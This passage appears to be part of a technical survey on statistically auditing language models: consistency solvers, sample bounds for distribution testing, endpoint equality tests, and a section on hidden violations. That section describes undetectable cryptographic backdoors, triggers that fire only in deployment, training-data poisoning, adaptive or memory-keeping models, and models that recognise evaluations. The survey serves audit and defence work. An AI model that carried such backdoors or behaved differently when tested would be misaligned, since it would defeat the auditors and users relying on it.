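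Another approach translates the answers into logic and checks them with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, wrote 390 case files about matters such as schedules and access rights, with about five related questions at a time. The model answers that the file implies a statement, contradicts it, or leaves its truth unknown. After each answer, the solver checks whether all the answers so far are consistent with the file and each other. If they aren't, it identifies a conflicting group, and the model gets up to two attempts to revise its answers. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1.

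| Method | Correct answers | Consistent sets of answers | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question separately | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Reasoning step by step | 84% | 60% | 1.16 |
| Majority of 20 attempts | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Solver check | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and revision | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

Better accuracy on single questions did little to improve consistency, while the solver raised the share of consistent sets by more than 30 percentage points. The proportion of "unknown" answers hardly changed, so the model did not become more consistent simply by giving definite answers less often. However, enforcing and measuring consistency both rely on the same kind of translation by a language model, and in a manual check, about 93% of the translations were right. If errors are independent, all five translations in a set are right only about 69% of the time. Salla and colleagues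 report that the faulty translations they found all became "unknown", which cannot contradict anything, so the solver may have missed some real contradictions.

A solver can also expose a bad translation. If a set of premises rules out both a statement and its negation, the premises are inconsistent. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a model that learned to use this test. In one problem, the test led the model to treat the assumptions it had added while translating the text as possibly wrong, and to reach the right answer.

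Where translation into logic is impractical, requiring the judge to give a concrete example can remove many false alarms. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) looks for conflicts in documents that specify how an AI assistant should behave. Asking a model to find inconsistent rules produced 221 reports, three of them valid. When each report had to include a specific situation in which both rules apply and no behaviour satisfies both, there were 13 reports, five of them valid, and the cost rose from $47 to $56. *CLASH* (2026) also uses a second stage to verify suspected contradictions, and confirmed five in the existing policies of a public university and a federal personnel manual.

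## Testing models whose answers are random

The tests so far assume that a model gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Language models usually don't, because they choose each token at random from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Each input therefore has a distribution of answers, and a query returns one sample from it.

Random answers change little for some rules. If every arithmetic answer should be right, any violation is an error, and the violation rate includes the model's randomness. The number of random checks needed to find a violation stays the same.

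Randomness matters more when the model is unsure. Suppose the model calls a contract enforceable in 70% of its answers, whichever of two wordings the auditor uses. The wording has no effect, but if the auditor samples one answer to each wording, the two answers will disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. A disagreement proves that one of the answers is wrong, but not that the model treats the wordings differently. To test for that, the auditor has to compare the distributions of answers to the two wordings. The test will usually have two-sided error, because a model that treats the wordings identically could also have produced almost any set of answers.

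### How many times to repeat a question

The standard distance between two distributions P and Q is the total variation distance,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summing over all answers x.

The total variation distance between two answer distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of answers. If one wording of a question produces "yes", "no" and "unsure" with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and another with 60%, 20% and 20%, the distance is 0.1. If both wordings are equally likely, someone who sees a single answer and guesses which wording produced it can be right at most 55% of the time. In this section, ε is a total variation distance.

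With only two possible answers, the distance is the difference γ between the two probabilities of "yes". The share of "yes" in m answers typically differs from the true probability p by about √(p(1 − p)/m). When p is not close to 0 or 1, m must be of order 1/γ² to make this error smaller than γ, and no other way of analysing the answers lowers that order.

Suppose a model answers "yes" 70% of the time to one wording of a question and 60% of the time to another. The auditor asks each wording 590 times, in separate conversations, and reports a difference if the shares of "yes" are more than 5.5 percentage points apart. This detects the difference about 95% of the time. If both probabilities were 65%, the same test would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. The paraphrase check now takes 1,180 queries, instead of the two that would be enough if the answers weren't random. Telling 70% from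 69% would take about 55,000 answers to each wording.

Estimating an answer's probability to within γ takes fewer repeats when the answer is rare. *Distribution Estimation under the Infinity Norm* (2024) gives the number of samples needed for a probability of at most p₀ as order p₀ log(1/η)/γ², where η is the failure probability. For example, telling 2% from 1% takes about 3,800 answers to each wording.

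An auditor looking for rare paraphrase failures must test many pairs and repeat each wording many times, so the total number of queries grows quickly. With 3,000 pairs and a 5% false-alarm rate per pair, about 150 pairs would fail by chance. Reducing the chance of even one false alarm to 5% takes about 1,600 answers per wording, or nearly ten million queries in total. Running the 590-answer test on every pair and then retesting only the failures with new answers takes about four million queries, though it misses slightly more real differences.

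### Testing a distribution over many outcomes

Many questions have far more than two possible answers. Suppose a tax office asks a model to pick case numbers at random for inspection from k = 1,000,000 cases, each of which should be equally likely. An auditor can test whether the cases are equally likely by counting collisions, which are pairs of samples with the same outcome, without estimating a million probabilities.

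Two samples from a distribution p collide with probability Σpᵢ², which is 1/k if p is uniform. If p is at distance ε from uniform, the differences |pᵢ − 1/k| add up to 2ε. Their squares add up to at least (2ε)²/k, because for a given total the sum of squares is smallest when all the differences are equal. This sum of squares also equals Σpᵢ² − 1/k, so the collision probability is at least (1 + 4ε²)/k.

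With 100,000 samples there are about five billion pairs, so a uniform model produces about 5,000 collisions. A model at distance 0.1 produces at least 5,200 on average. The count typically varies by about 70 by chance, so a threshold of 5,100 usually distinguishes the two correctly. In general, the expected excess in collisions grows as ε²m²/k for m samples, while the chance variation grows as m/√k. The auditor therefore needs on the order of √k/ε² samples.

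Goldreich and Ron proposed this test in 2000, but their analysis gave a bound of order √k/ε⁴. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016), in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness*, proved that order √k/ε² is enough for the same test, which is 100 times smaller at ε = 0.1 and matches a lower bound Paninski published in 2008. The constant in their proof would raise the number of samples in the example to about 80 million, far more than the direct calculation suggests the test needs.

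The dependence on √k is unavoidable with ordinary samples. Canonne, Ron and Servedio (2012), in *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples*, explain this with a model that picks only from a random half of the outcomes, and so is at distance 1/2 from uniform. With far fewer than √k samples, this model and a uniform one will probably both produce a list of random outcomes with no repeats, so the auditor can't tell which model produced it.

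Comparing two unknown distributions is harder. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, draw equally large samples from both and calculate

Σ [(Xᵢ − Yᵢ)² − Xᵢ − Yᵢ] / (Xᵢ + Yᵢ),

where outcome i appears Xᵢ times in one sample and Yᵢ times in the other. If the distributions are equal, each appearance is equally likely to be in either sample, like a fair coin flip. The average of (Xᵢ − Yᵢ)² is then Xᵢ + Yᵢ, so the sum is zero on average. If the distributions differ, the sum tends to be positive. An outcome that appears only once adds exactly zero, so this test also depends on repeats.

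The extra difficulty comes from common outcomes. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) describes pairs of distributions that are identical on the common outcomes and differ only on rare ones. Repeats of the common outcomes hide the few informative repeats of rare ones. An auditor who knows one of the distributions can allow for its common outcomes in advance.

The table compares these tasks, ignoring constants.

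| Task | Order of samples | For k = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell uniform from ε-far | √k/ε² | 100,000 |
| Tell a match with a known distribution from ε-far | √k/ε² | 100,000 |
| Tell two equal unknown distributions from ε-far | the larger of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √k/ε² | 215,000 |
| Estimate the distance from uniform to within ε | k/(ε² log k) | 7 million |
| Learn the whole distribution to within ε | k/ε² | 100 million |

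Estimating the distance takes many more samples because a small sample from a uniform distribution does not look uniform. After 100,000 draws from a million equally likely cases, about 90% of the cases will not have appeared. An auditor who treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities would estimate the distance from uniform as about 0.9 instead of zero. *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) corrects for this by replacing the absolute differences with polynomials wherever the observed and reference probabilities are too close to compare reliably. With n samples, the corrected estimator is about as accurate as the one that uses observed frequencies is with n log n.

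Tolerant testing, which also accepts distributions that are merely close, lies between the two extremes. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) found in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* that a small tolerance doesn't increase the order of the number of samples needed. In the example, a tester can accept distances up to about 0.001 without such an increase. Accepting distances up to 0.05 while rejecting those above 0.1 takes nearly k samples, up to a logarithmic factor and the dependence on ε.

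Repeating a test to lower its failure probability to η multiplies the number of samples by about log(1/η). *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020) gives a test of whether two unknown distributions over k outcomes are the same, in which the k^(2/3) term in the number of samples grows only as the cube root of log(1/η).

### Why whole texts need another kind of access

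These bounds are useless when each whole text is treated as a separate outcome. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10¹²⁷⁷ possible texts of 250 tokens. The square root of that number is still about 10⁶³⁸. Real models give most of these texts almost no probability, but two long answers still rarely match exactly, so there are few collisions to count.

One solution is to reduce each text to something simpler, such as its final verdict. This cannot increase the distance between two distributions, so if the verdict distributions differ, the text distributions do too. However, the text distributions can differ even when the verdict distributions are the same.

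Another approach is to ask for more informative samples. Canonne, Ron and Servedio let the tester choose a set of outcomes and receive a sample from the distribution restricted to that set. Suppose half of the million cases have probability 1.2 in a million and the other half 0.8 in a million, so the model is at distance 0.1 from uniform. Half of all random pairs contain one case of each kind. When restricted to such a pair, the model picks the likelier case 60% of the time, and a few hundred samples are enough to detect this. Testing several pairs takes a few thousand samples instead of 100,000, and the number does not grow with k.

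If only a few cases have extra probability, random pairs will usually miss them. The tester therefore takes one member of each pair from the model's own output, where the likelier cases appear more often. This makes the method adaptive. *On the Power of Conditional Samples in Distribution Testing* (2012) shows that the number of samples a non-adaptive tester needs to test uniformity depends on k. But conditional samples are not a practical improvement for every task. Canonne, Ron and Servedio's method for estimating the distance from uniform uses about 1/ε²⁰ queries, which is 10²⁰ at ε = 0.1.

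An auditor can often draw a conditional sample from a language model by supplying the beginning of an answer and letting the model continue. This samples from the model's distribution restricted to texts with that beginning. Some services also return the probabilities of possible next tokens. Telling the model to choose between two cases does not produce a conditional sample, because the instruction is a new prompt and may change the probabilities of the model's answers.

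*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this helps in estimating the distance between two models. In the table, n is the length of the text, K is the largest number of tokens that can come next, and one query returns one next token or its probabilities. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Access | Order of queries | For n = 100, K = 20 and ε = 0.1 |
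|---|---|---|
| Whole texts only | at least √(Kⁿ) | at least 10⁶⁵ |
| A sampled next token after any beginning | n²K/ε² | 20 million |
| All next-token probabilities after any beginning | n/ε² | 10,000 |

The method for known probabilities is short. Generate a text x from model P. Multiply its next-token probabilities under each model to get P(x) and Q(x), and record 1 − Q(x)/P(x), or zero if this is negative. The average of the recorded values over many texts is the total variation distance, because

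Σ P(x) × max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)) = Σ max(0, P(x) − Q(x)) = TV(P, Q).

Every recorded value lies between 0 and 1, so the number of texts needed does not depend on how many texts are possible. For an estimate within 0.1 with 95% confidence, 185 texts of any length are enough. Price and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least on the order of n/ε² queries.

They used this approach to compare vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models, on identical weights of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. For texts of 500 tokens, the distance was 0.586, so the best possible guesser, given a single text, could tell about 79% of the time which program had produced it. Tiny differences in calculation accumulate over hundreds of tokens. About half of the distance came from texts in which one program had chosen a token that was not among the other's 20 most likely. Scoring the same texts in batches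 of a different size changed the estimate to 0.363 or 0.423.

Total variation counts every change of wording, so two programs can be this far apart even if their answers are equally good. Exact equality is therefore the wrong standard for long texts, because with enough samples a test for it would reject almost any two ways of running the same model.

The returned probabilities can themselves vary between calls, which makes identical models look different. Price and colleagues average repeated calls to reduce this error. In one comparison, as they added repeats, the apparent distance between two settings that ran the same code kept shrinking, while the distance between two settings that really differed levelled off above zero.

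### Do two endpoints serve the same model?

Companies often run open-weight models for customers through an endpoint, an address to which software sends prompts. To save money, a provider might use a compressed version without telling anyone. A customer can check for this by comparing the endpoint's answers with answers from the published weights. Testing the paraphrase rule poses the same statistical problem, except that the answers being compared come from two wordings of a prompt.

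Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, replace exact collisions with partial ones. They measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same token or character. Their statistic is the average similarity within the first set of answers, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the statistic is zero on average.

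Partial matches are common even when no two answers are identical, so the test works with few samples. But it compares only how often each token appears at each position. If one model outputs AA or BB with equal probability, and another outputs AB or BA with equal probability, the test can't tell them apart, although they never produce the same answer.

In simulations with 25 prompts, 50-token answers and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected compression and watermarking with a median probability of 77.4%, using an average of ten samples per prompt. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model. It also lost power when it compared characters instead of tokens, which is often necessary because endpoints return plain text. When comparing characters from Llama 3.1 8B, it always detected 4-bit compression but detected 8-bit compression only 7% of the time, barely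 above the 5% false-alarm rate.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints that nine providers were using to serve four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One provider's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The audit may have missed some compressed models, because it compared characters and failed an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. The audit also couldn't identify the cause of a failure, which could be compression, a bug or an undisclosed setting.

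Price and colleagues note that later work found this test less effective when a provider replaces the model only part of the time. If a fifth of requests go to a cheaper model, every difference in probability shrinks to a fifth of its size, so an auditor needs about 25 times as many samples.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) compare an endpoint's answers with those of a genuine copy of the model that the auditor runs locally. The auditor scores each answer from the endpoint by how highly the copy would have ranked its tokens, then finds where that score falls among the scores of the copy's own answers to the same prompt. If the endpoint runs the same model, every position is equally likely, so the auditor tests whether the positions, scaled from 0 to 1, are uniformly distributed. The auditor can spread the queries over many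 ordinary prompts, which makes the audit harder for a provider to recognize. In experiments with compressed, harmfully fine-tuned and fully substituted models, the test detected changes more often than earlier methods did with the same limited number of queries. The test requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

### A tester without a gap

Another approach is to compare a model with a simpler one that people can analyse. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine whose weighted transitions give each text a probability. If a language model's distribution is close to the automaton's, facts proved about the automaton hold approximately for the model.

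Their tester chooses a length θ that the automaton's texts rarely exceed. It rejects the model if too many of the model's texts are longer than θ, and otherwise runs a tolerant test on the rest. They measure distance by Σ|P(x) − Q(x)|, which is twice the total variation distance.

The main theorem cannot be right as printed. It states that the tester accepts every model at distance below ε and rejects every model at distance above ε, with no gap between the two. Suppose the automaton outputs "yes" half the time and ε is 0.2. The tester would have to accept a model that outputs "yes" with probability 59.99% and reject one that does so with probability 60.01%. The number of samples needed to tell two such models apart grows without limit as both probabilities approach 60%, but the theorem gives a fixed number.

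The error in the proof is the claim that short texts contribute less than ε/3 if the total distance is below ε and long texts contribute at most 2ε/3. Long texts may contribute nothing, in which case short texts can account for almost all of ε. The tolerant test inside the algorithm does have a gap, since it accepts distances below ε/3 and rejects those above ε. Treating all texts longer than θ as a single outcome repairs the method. This lowers the distance by less than 2ε/3, because the automaton gives those texts a total probability below ε/3. The repaired tester accepts models at distances up to ε/3 and rejects those at 5ε/3 or more.

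The method is still impractical after the repair, because the number of samples it needs grows almost in proportion to the number of possible texts, which grows exponentially with θ. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of ten tokens. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on a real language model, and they name this exponential growth as the main obstacle.

### Differences on prompts outside the test

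An endpoint can pass an equality test on 25 prompts and still differ from the reference model on every other prompt. In practice, changing a model often affects its answers to unrelated prompts too. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on computer code, their test detected the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages, more than half the time after only 42 training steps. But this result applies to ordinary fine-tuning. A provider could instead send only the requests on one topic to another model, and prompts on other topics would not reveal the switch.

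Choosing new prompts at random for each audit helps only if the difference affects many prompts. If it affects 0.1% of them, a random sample of 25 has a 2.5% chance of including an affected one. The auditor needs about 3,000 prompts to be likely to include one, as with any violation this rare. Even then, a statistic that averages over all the prompts would hardly differ between the two endpoints, because the total variation distance between their distributions of prompt-and-answer pairs is at most 0.001. The auditor would have to test each prompt separately, with enough repeats to rule out chance.

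## Models that hide their violations

The tests described so far assume a fixed function. They can fail when someone has hidden the violations so that only the holder of a secret can find them, when answers depend on what the auditor has already asked, or when the model changes after the audit.

### Violations that only a secret key can reach

Suppose a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company could build in a backdoor, a hidden way to change the outcome, and sell its use to applicants. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that the bank can't rule this out by querying the model. They assume only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Every training procedure then has a backdoored version with these properties:

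- Whoever holds the key can reverse the model's decision on any input by changing the input slightly.
- Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.
- Seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone without the key to produce new ones.

The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves differently only when part of the input is a valid signature on the rest.

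If a signature has 256 bits and each application has one valid signature, the backdoor affects one input in 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. The backdoored model's distance from the original is practically zero, so a tester that accepts the original will almost certainly accept the backdoored version. Yet changing at most 256 bits of any application can reverse the decision. The company can use its key to produce as many of these triggers as it likes, but random search could not find them.

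For some simple models, even reading the weights doesn't help detect a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction applies to networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data. This backdoor is easier to steal, because anyone who sees how one input was altered can trigger it on other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept, since developers normally train all the layers of a network.

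The bank may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. One method adds random noise to copies of the input and averages the model's outputs on them, which takes a constant number of queries. It works only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, and more noise makes the model less accurate. For linear functions, the self-corrector avoids this limitation by querying the model only at uniformly random inputs, which almost never contain a trigger. Further training is less reliable, because the company can build the network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged.

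Srivastava proves a related theorem about a model that is safe in tests but unsafe in use. Each input is a pair of n-bit strings, x and π, and is a trigger if f(π) = x for a secret one-way function f. A random test input is a trigger with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The deployer has a trapdoor, secret information that makes f easy to reverse, and uses it to make every deployment input a trigger. According to the theorem, no efficient evaluator without the trapdoor can tell the unsafe model from a safe one noticeably better than by guessing.

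This depends on the evaluator being unable to compute f. Otherwise, the evaluator could pick any π, compute f(π), and query the pair. Digital signatures remove this assumption, because knowing how to check a signature doesn't let anyone produce one.

Srivastava's theorem also needs a stronger assumption than one-wayness. The RSA function, a standard example of a one-way function with a trapdoor, raises a number to a fixed power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number. It maps 1 to 1 whatever the key, so an evaluator could find a trigger with one query, the pair (1, 1). The proof works if f's outputs look random to anyone without the key.

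Even then, the evaluator must have no access to real inputs. If every input in use is a trigger, replaying one logged request reveals the unsafe behaviour.

### Whether such backdoors are realistic

These constructions are arguably artificial and unlike typical trained models. The best evidence on this point concerns poisoning, in which an attacker adds examples to a model's training data to teach it a backdoor. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who acts only through the labels of the training examples cannot create a cryptographically protected backdoor.

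The proof treats the attack as a learning problem. Suppose an attacker trains a model to recognise triggers using 10,000 labelled examples. A defender who has 10,000 such examples and knows the training procedure can train a model that recognises triggers about as well as the attacker's. If a trigger rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's model can't learn it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy trigger rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum modulo 1,024 was at least 512. The table shows how accurately the models told new triggers from other lists, where guessing would score 50%.

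| Secret rule | Attacker's models | Defender's models |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Weighted sum | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models still scored 82% to 87% on their training examples, so they had memorized many of them without learning the rule. In three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as the trigger, defenders were nearly as accurate as attackers.

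This is reassuring about outsiders who can only slip examples into the training data. But a developer also controls the weights and the random numbers used in training, which the cryptographic constructions rely on. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights, so such backdoors are not limited to simple networks.

The defender also needs examples of triggers, which may be hard to get. Kaneko tried to obtain them from the backdoored models with an existing method that searches for suspicious strings. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. For three to eight strings, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples as with perfect labels. For ten, most attempts failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples.

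### Programs that remember earlier queries

A tester also assumes that asking one question does not change the answer to the next. In *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings*, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1989) studied programs that break this assumption. The assumption can fail without any intent to deceive. Kilian and Rubinfeld (1992) point out in *Interactive Proofs with Space Bounded Provers* that hardware faults can develop over time, and that running a program on some inputs can affect its later behaviour.

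Kilian and Rubinfeld show how to adapt a checker to a program that stores at most s bits between queries. Such a program switches between at most 2ˢ fixed functions, one for each state of its memory, so ten bits allow up to 1,024 functions. Suppose all of them are ε-far from the rule, and a tester with one-sided error accepts each with probability at most 1/3.

The auditor first runs the tester eight times. Each of the 1,024 functions would pass all eight runs with probability at most (1/3)⁸, or 1/6,561, so the probability that any of them would pass is at most about 16%. If the tests used m queries in total, the auditor then repeats 3m queries chosen at random from them, and rejects the program if any answer has changed.

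Suppose the program passed the first stage although none of its functions would have passed alone. Each function then disagrees with at least one recorded answer. Whatever state the program is in, a random repeat reveals a changed answer with probability at least 1/m, so the probability that 3m repeats reveal none is at most e⁻³, or about 5%. The program therefore passes both stages with probability at most about 21%.

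The number of queries grows in proportion to s, which makes the method impractical for a service that can store gigabytes of past conversations. The method also rejects honest models whose answers are random, because their answers change when the auditor repeats a question.

Wiping the program's memory helps the auditor, but even a little leftover memory can matter. Kilian and Rubinfeld prove that if s bits survive each of w wipes, the program's chance of passing is at most 2^(sw) times that of the best program with no memory. If two bits survive each of ten wipes, the chance could be about a million times higher, so the auditor would need a test with a correspondingly small failure probability.

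An auditor with two copies of the model that can't communicate with each other has a simpler option. *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems* explains that a checker can use one respondent to verify that another's answers do not depend on earlier questions. The auditor asks one copy the whole series of questions and asks the other a single question chosen at random from the series. If the model's answers are not random, a difference between the two copies' answers to that question shows that the first copy's answer depended on earlier questions.

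### Testing while an adversary changes the answers

*Sublinear-Time Computation in the Presence of Online Erasures* (Kalemaj, Raskhodnikova and Varma, 2021) studies a stronger adversary, which can delete t of the function's outputs after each query. The adversary knows the tester's method and past queries, but not its future random choices. For example, a company under investigation might have to hand over the record an auditor requests, but could then destroy related ones.

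The linearity test fails against an adversary that can delete even one output per query. After the auditor has queried x and y, the third query must be x + y, so the adversary deletes the output at x + y. *Homomorphism Testing with Resilience to Online Manipulations* (Kelman, Meir and colleagues, 2025) notes that each query is uniformly random on its own, but the first two determine the third.

Kalemaj and colleagues make the last query unpredictable. The tester first queries a set of random strings, then picks a random subset containing an even number of them and queries the sum of those strings. For a linear function, the outputs on the subset add up to the output on the sum. If the function is ε-far from linear, a check with any fixed even number of random strings fails with probability at least ε. The number must be even because a function that outputs the opposite of the first bit passes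 every check with an odd number of strings, although its distance from linear is 1/2.

Suppose the adversary can delete a million outputs after each query and the reserve contains 40 long strings. There are about 550 billion possible sums, and the adversary can have deleted at most 40 million of them, so the next query hits a deleted output with probability below 0.01%. If the tester made only 20 queries, the adversary could delete nearly every sum of the earlier ones, so every tester needs more than log₂ t queries. *Property Testing with Online Adversaries* (Ben-Eliezer, Kelman and colleagues, 2023) gives a tester that needs only on the order of 1/ε or log t queries, whichever is larger. It also works if the adversary replaces outputs with false ones instead of deleting them.

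For arithmetic on ordinary numbers, Kelman and colleagues' tester also adds or subtracts each number at random, because a tester that only adds can miss a constant error. Suppose a model should multiply by 37 and keep the last six digits, but it also adds 200,000 to every answer. If an auditor adds up six of its answers, the errors total 1,200,000, which leaves 200,000 when only the last six digits are kept. The model's answer for the sum of the six inputs is also off by 200,000, so the model passes every check that adds six numbers. The tester with random signs needs on the order of 1/ε + log t queries.

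Polynomials of higher degree are harder to test because their checks have more structure for the adversary to exploit. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove that testing for degree at most d takes at least on the order of (log t)ᵈ queries, where t is the number of deletions per query. When t is a million, this is about 400 queries for degree 2 and 8,000 for degree 3, ignoring constants. *Optimal Testing of Reed-Muller Codes with an Online Adversary* (2026) gives testers whose dependence on t matches this lower bound when the degree and number system are fixed.

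Some rules about order can't be tested in this setting. Suppose a model sets a credit limit for each income level, and the limit should never fall as income rises. From the lowest income up, its limits are £200, £100, £400, £300, £600, £500 and so on. Half of these limits must change to put the list in order, but each one conflicts only with the other limit in its pair. Whenever the auditor queries one limit, the adversary deletes the other, so the auditor only sees limits that are in order. Kalemaj and colleagues prove that for ε up to 1/12, no tester succeeds against even one deletion per query, however many queries it makes.

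Their proof requires many different output values. If the model only approves or refuses loans, about 1/ε random queries are still enough, because each wrong approval conflicts with many refusals and the adversary cannot delete them all. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues show that credit limits can also be tested if the adversary makes fewer than about ε deletions per query, which at ε = 1% means about one deletion per hundred queries, ignoring constants. A tester that submits two queries at once, before the adversary can react, can tolerate a higher deletion rate.

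Forecasts for an event and its negation have the same weakness as these credit limits, because each answer can conflict with only one other. A model that has stored its 60% forecast for an event can answer 40% when the auditor asks about the negation, even if it would have answered 55% in a new conversation. Repeating questions at random would not reveal this if the model has stored all its answers. The auditor should put the two questions to separate copies of the model at the same time.

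### Updates and models that recognise tests

An audit describes the version of the model that the auditor queried, but the owner may later change it. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *On the Hardness of Auditing Model Properties Under Updates*, study owners who update their models strategically. The auditor wants to estimate a property from few labelled samples and to determine which updates would preserve it. One such property is statistical parity, which requires a model to approve different groups at equal rates. For this property, Ajarra and Basu introduce the SP dimension, which measures how complex the permitted updates are and determines how many samples are enough for any distribution of inputs. Their framework also covers prediction error and robustness.

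An update that changes at most a share u of a model's outputs increases the model's distance from a consistency rule by at most u. An auditor who still has the old version can compare the two versions on 300 new random inputs. If the versions agree on all 300, the auditor can be 95% confident that the update changed fewer than 1% of outputs, so a distance of 0.5% can have grown to at most 1.5%. The inputs must be new because the owner could have preserved the old answers on those used in the first audit.

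A model can also behave differently during an audit without any update if it can distinguish test questions from real ones. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Such a model may still be a fixed function of its input, so the theorems still apply to the inputs the auditor draws, but good results on recognisable test questions may be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Auditors can reduce this problem by testing on real requests with their usual context, but many property-testing algorithms need random or specially constructed inputs that look nothing like requests.

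### What access to the inside of a model adds

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than a model's answers. They distinguish these kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Test questions and attacks by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Searches guided by that information |
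| White-box | Weights, internal activity and further training | Stronger attacks, study of the model's workings, and a search for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Tests aimed at likely weaknesses, and a way to trace faults to their source |

Casper and colleagues argue mainly that the input space is too large to cover, so black-box auditors must guess which inputs matter. They add that a developer who knows the tests can correct the answers on them without fixing the underlying fault. Black-box access can also hide which part of a system is responsible for an answer. For instance, if a filter blocks harmful outputs, the auditor can't tell what the model would do without it. They conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that close scrutiny requires white-box and outside-the-box access. To protect trade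 secrets, they suggest that auditors could run any analysis on the developer's own computers without being able to copy the weights.

Token probabilities make it feasible to compare two models' distributions over long texts. With ordinary samples alone, this comparison would require an astronomical number of queries. A copy of the weights solves the problems of memory and manipulation, because the auditor can restore the model to the same state before every query. The auditor must still check that the deployed model has the same weights as the copy.

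Srivastava's bounds show that black-box evaluation can fail in the worst case, whatever questions the auditor chooses. Kaneko shows that an auditor with white-box access can reconstruct a poisoned trigger rule, but only if they already have representative triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues' earlier result on random first layers shows that weights alone do not always reveal a backdoor, so white-box access can't rule one out.

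Srivastava tries to calculate how much white-box access helps with estimating risk. The auditor uses a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether an input is a trigger. Let α₁ be the share of triggers that the probe flags and α₀ the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves unflagged, and let γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. A perfect probe has γ = 1, and one that guesses has γ = 0. To estimate the average loss in deployment to within ε_R, with failure probability η, Srivastava's published bound is

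m ≥ (18/(γ²ε_R²)) ln(12/η).

For α₀ = 95%, α₁ = 85%, ε_R = 0.05 and η = 0.05, the formula gives about 61,700 samples each from deployment and evaluation. The trigger rate does not appear in the formula, so rare triggers seem to require no extra samples.

The auditor must know the probe's accuracy precisely. If a share q of inputs is flagged, the estimated trigger rate is (q − (1 − α₀))/γ. With this probe and q = 6%, the estimate is 1.25%. If α₀ were 94%, all the flags could be false alarms and the true rate would be zero. Measuring the accuracy requires known triggers, which the auditor lacks if someone has hidden them.

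The bound is also doubtful, because the proof that the loss estimates are unbiased contains an algebraic error. Suppose triggers make up 1% of inputs and have a loss of 1, while all other inputs have a loss of 0. The true average loss is 1%. With the same probe and unlimited data, Srivastava's formulas give −2.4%. Weighting each average by the share of inputs it covers removes the bias, but the auditor has to divide by the trigger rate, so rarer triggers require more samples after all.

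If the auditor can grade the model's answers to deployment inputs, they don't need the probe for this purpose, because the average loss on 738 random inputs is within 0.05 of the true average with 95% probability. A probe is more useful when grading takes a lot of time or money, since it can run on every request and flag suspicious ones for closer inspection.

### Proofs supplied by the developer

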